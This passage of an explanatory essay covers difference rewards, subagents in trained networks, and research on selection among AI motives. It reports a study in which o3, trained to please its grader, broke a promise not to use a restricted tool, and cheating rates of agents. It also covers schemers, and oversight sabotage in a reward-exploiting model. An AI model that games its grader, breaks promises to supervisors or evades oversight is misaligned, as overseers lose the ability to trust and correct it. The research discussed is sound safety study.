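Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to reward each part for the difference it makes, as Colby and Tumer's difference evaluation does:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z describes what every part is doing, and "without i" means removing part i and leaving the others unchanged. Wolpert and Tumer named this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues call it difference rewards in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

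In the traffic example, G is minus the total cost. Without the driver, the other five drivers' total cost would be 399. While the driver uses the link, D is −552 + 399 = −153. After the switch, it is −524 + 399 = −125. D and G both rise by 28.

The two always match in this way, because nothing the driver does can affect a score that leaves the driver out. For any change to part i alone:

change in Dᵢ = change in G

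The guarantee doesn't cover several parts changing at once. Suppose two routers each send one packet over a shared link, which costs x³ in total for x packets, so the total is 8. Each router also has a private link that costs 2. If one router switches to its private link, the total falls to 1 + 2 = 3, so each has a reason to switch, but if both do, the total is 4.

Wolpert and Tumer tested a version of their method in simulated networks. When every router instead sent its packets down the lowest-cost path, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher, even though those routers had more accurate information.

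Giving every part the whole score G would pass the same test, but in a large system that score mostly reflects what the other parts did. Chung (2023), in *Unbiased Weight Maximization*, blames this noise for slow learning in networks that send a single reward to every unit. Subtracting the score the system would get without part i removes much of the noise, but not all of it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that objectives fully aligned with G can't, in general, also depend only on each part's own action.

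A module's separate objective can improve the whole network's performance without measuring it. Chung (2020), in *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained each hidden unit to increase the overall size of its outgoing weights. Later units tend to strengthen the connections that help them earn reward, so a unit can increase its weights by being useful to them. Chung proved that this training rule approximately follows the gradient of the shared reward on average. Networks trained this way learned much faster than networks in which every unit received the same reward, and slightly slower than networks trained with backpropagation. Chung describes the units as competing, but they don't produce copies of themselves, and their competition helps the network.

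### What carries over to gradient descent

For a network that can use backpropagation, difference rewards turn out to add nothing. Let G be the negative of the network's loss L, and let part i be a module. The score without the module doesn't depend on the module's parameters, so its gradient for them is zero. That leaves:

∇Dᵢ = ∇G = −∇L

Backpropagation already supplies this direction, so difference rewards add nothing when an engineer runs the full backward pass, and the engineer can't compute their gradient without it. They are more useful when a part learns by trial and error from a score, as a worker policy can, or when an engineer has to decide which experts to copy or delete.

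Weakening an agent's incentives carries over only partly to training a module. Halving the module's loss halves its gradient but leaves the direction unchanged, so training for twice as long reaches about the same parameters. With Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, halving the loss makes almost no difference. To weaken the incentive, the engineer has to stop training the module sooner or give its loss a small weight relative to the shared loss.

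Joint training carries over completely because it is ordinary backpropagation. It closes the specification gap but not the learned-goal gap, and it requires more memory and waiting time.

### Subagents under one loss

A network trained on a shared loss might still develop subagents, meaning parts that each act on their own consistent preferences. People in AI safety have suggested several reasons for this, one of which is speed. An animal facing a predator has to fight or flee at once, and the right choice depends on how strong and fast the predator is. If that becomes clear only at the last moment, the animal may do better to work out both responses in parallel and then pick one.

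Another possible reason is that demands change. An animal that always needs food but meets predators only now and then may more easily acquire a separate system for hiding than rebuild the one for feeding. Gradient descent may also find small circuits more easily than one large circuit that serves every goal.

All of this is speculative. A proposed test would supply a network with the deciding fact only at its last layer, then check whether the earlier layers had computed a separate policy for each case.

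The delegation reading adds little here. Nobody wrote one target for fighting and another for fleeing, so the parts have no separate losses to compare with the shared one. The fitness reading is somewhat reassuring, because the parts succeed or fail together. But neither reading explains why there would be two parts instead of one, which depends on the tasks and on what gradient descent reaches easily. Neither helps predict what the network would do in unfamiliar conditions, where it might pick the fleeing policy when nothing was dangerous.

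### Selection among motives

The concept of fitness has been developed further for whole models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a behavioural selection model, used to work out which motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that training and developers select. In this model, a motivation is fit if the behaviour it produces gives it influence over what the AI does after deployment. Usually this happens because an action earns a reward, which reinforces whatever produced the action.

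Selection alone doesn't determine which motivation an AI develops, because very different motivations can produce nearly the same behaviour during training. A fitness-seeker wants influence itself, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. A schemer wants something that influence would make possible, such as long-term power. An AI might also have a kludge, a bundle of unrelated motives that happen to add up to the right behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal may have an advantage because it applies everywhere, and that a schemer's extra reasoning might weaken if training never uses it.

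In this account, fitness belongs to motives inside a complete AI model, so it requires no separate losses. Separate rewards still matter. Suppose developers train an AI to confess to cheating and reward the confession separately from the original work. An AI that cares only about the reward for its current task has no reason to protect the reward for the work while it is confessing. The separation helps the developers, just as a company benefits from paying its auditors regardless of what they find.

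The main risk under this model is repeated selection. Developers could honestly offer an AI control of its own training inside a sealed container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wanted only immediate reward would accept if it believed the offer, while one that wanted to remain in use would refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to replace it. If the developers kept rejecting or retraining the AIs that accepted, they could end up with one whose aims were harder to detect.

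This argument comes without an experiment, but it applies the fitness reading well, because developers do keep some versions of a model and abandon others. Economists would call this danger adverse selection. The two readings agree here because the developers' test both filters versions and imperfectly measures what the developers want.

### A model that learned to follow its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) documents an unintended goal, or something close to one, in OpenAI's o3, without separate losses for parts of the network. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed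 what the model believed about the grader.

They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, is:

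grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

In one test, o3 promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap also tended to grow across 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, though more in some tests than in others. Comparisons between two parties, neither of them the grader, changed much less.

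This growth fits the delegation reading, on which harm increases with optimisation, and can be explained without any copying of modules. However, more training isn't harmful in itself, because the effect depends on what the reward encourages as well as how strongly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed two versions of o3-mini, a smaller model, through reinforcement learning. Deception about tools and sabotage of oversight became more common during training in the version that exploited flaws in its reward, and less common in the other.

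But a distorted measure doesn't fully explain what happened to o3. Even a perfect grader would give the same score to a model that followed the grader and a model that followed the developers, so it couldn't favour the second. This is a learned-goal gap, which improving the grader wouldn't necessarily close. The behavioural selection model includes grader-following among the motives that might emerge, but it also allows for schemers and kludges. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Neither reading shows whether a distinct part of the network was responsible.

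In practice, developers rely heavily on better measures. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. The startup Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several other developers' models exceeded 10%. Low rates are good news about behaviour, but a model that follows its grader will also avoid cheating if it expects a penalty. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for grader-following at intervals during training and after release.

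### An experiment to separate the readings

An experimenter could distinguish between the readings by testing shared and separate losses, each with and without copying. Nobody seems to have done this with a network trained by gradient descent, but a version might go as follows.

An experiment could use a small language model with four blocks and eight versions of each block. At every training step, the experimenter picks one version of each block at random, joins them into a network and trains it. In two groups, the blocks learn from the network's loss. In two others, stop-gradients isolate the blocks and each learns from its own loss. One group of each kind keeps all its versions to the end. In the other group of each kind, the experimenter replaces the two worst versions of each block with slightly altered copies of the two best every thousand steps. The experimenter ranks versions by their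 own losses in the separate-loss group, and by the average loss of the networks they join in the shared-loss group.

Harm to the whole is how much higher the final network's error is than in the shared-loss group without copying. Suppose the error is 10 in both shared-loss groups and 12 with separate losses and no copying. If the error with separate losses and copying is also 12, the distorted losses explain all the harm, but if it is 16, copying has added to it.

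More harm in the group with copying wouldn't by itself establish the fitness reading, because copying the best versions also pushes the separate losses down. The experimenter should compare the two separate-loss groups when their blocks have reached the same separate loss. If the group with copying still does more harm, stronger optimisation can't fully explain the difference. Adding a group that copies versions chosen at random would show how much of the remaining difference comes from losing variety.

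To test for resistance to change, the experimenter should save every version, including the ones that copying replaced, and retrain them all on the shared loss for the same number of steps. On the delegation reading, versions from the two separate-loss groups should recover about equally well if they start from similar losses. If selection has favoured resistance, the versions with the most descendants should recover more slowly than the others, and their descendants more slowly still. The experimenter would have to count dead units separately, since they also resist retraining, but their resistance doesn't help them get copied.

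Blocks that predict text may never acquire goals, so the experimenter could repeat the design with worker policies that plan routes through mazes. After training, the experimenter would test the workers in mazes that separate the rewarded object from its usual colour, as in the blue-door example that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. If workers in the shared-loss groups pursued the colour as often as workers in the other groups, separate losses would not be the source of the gap between the learned goal and the rewarded one.
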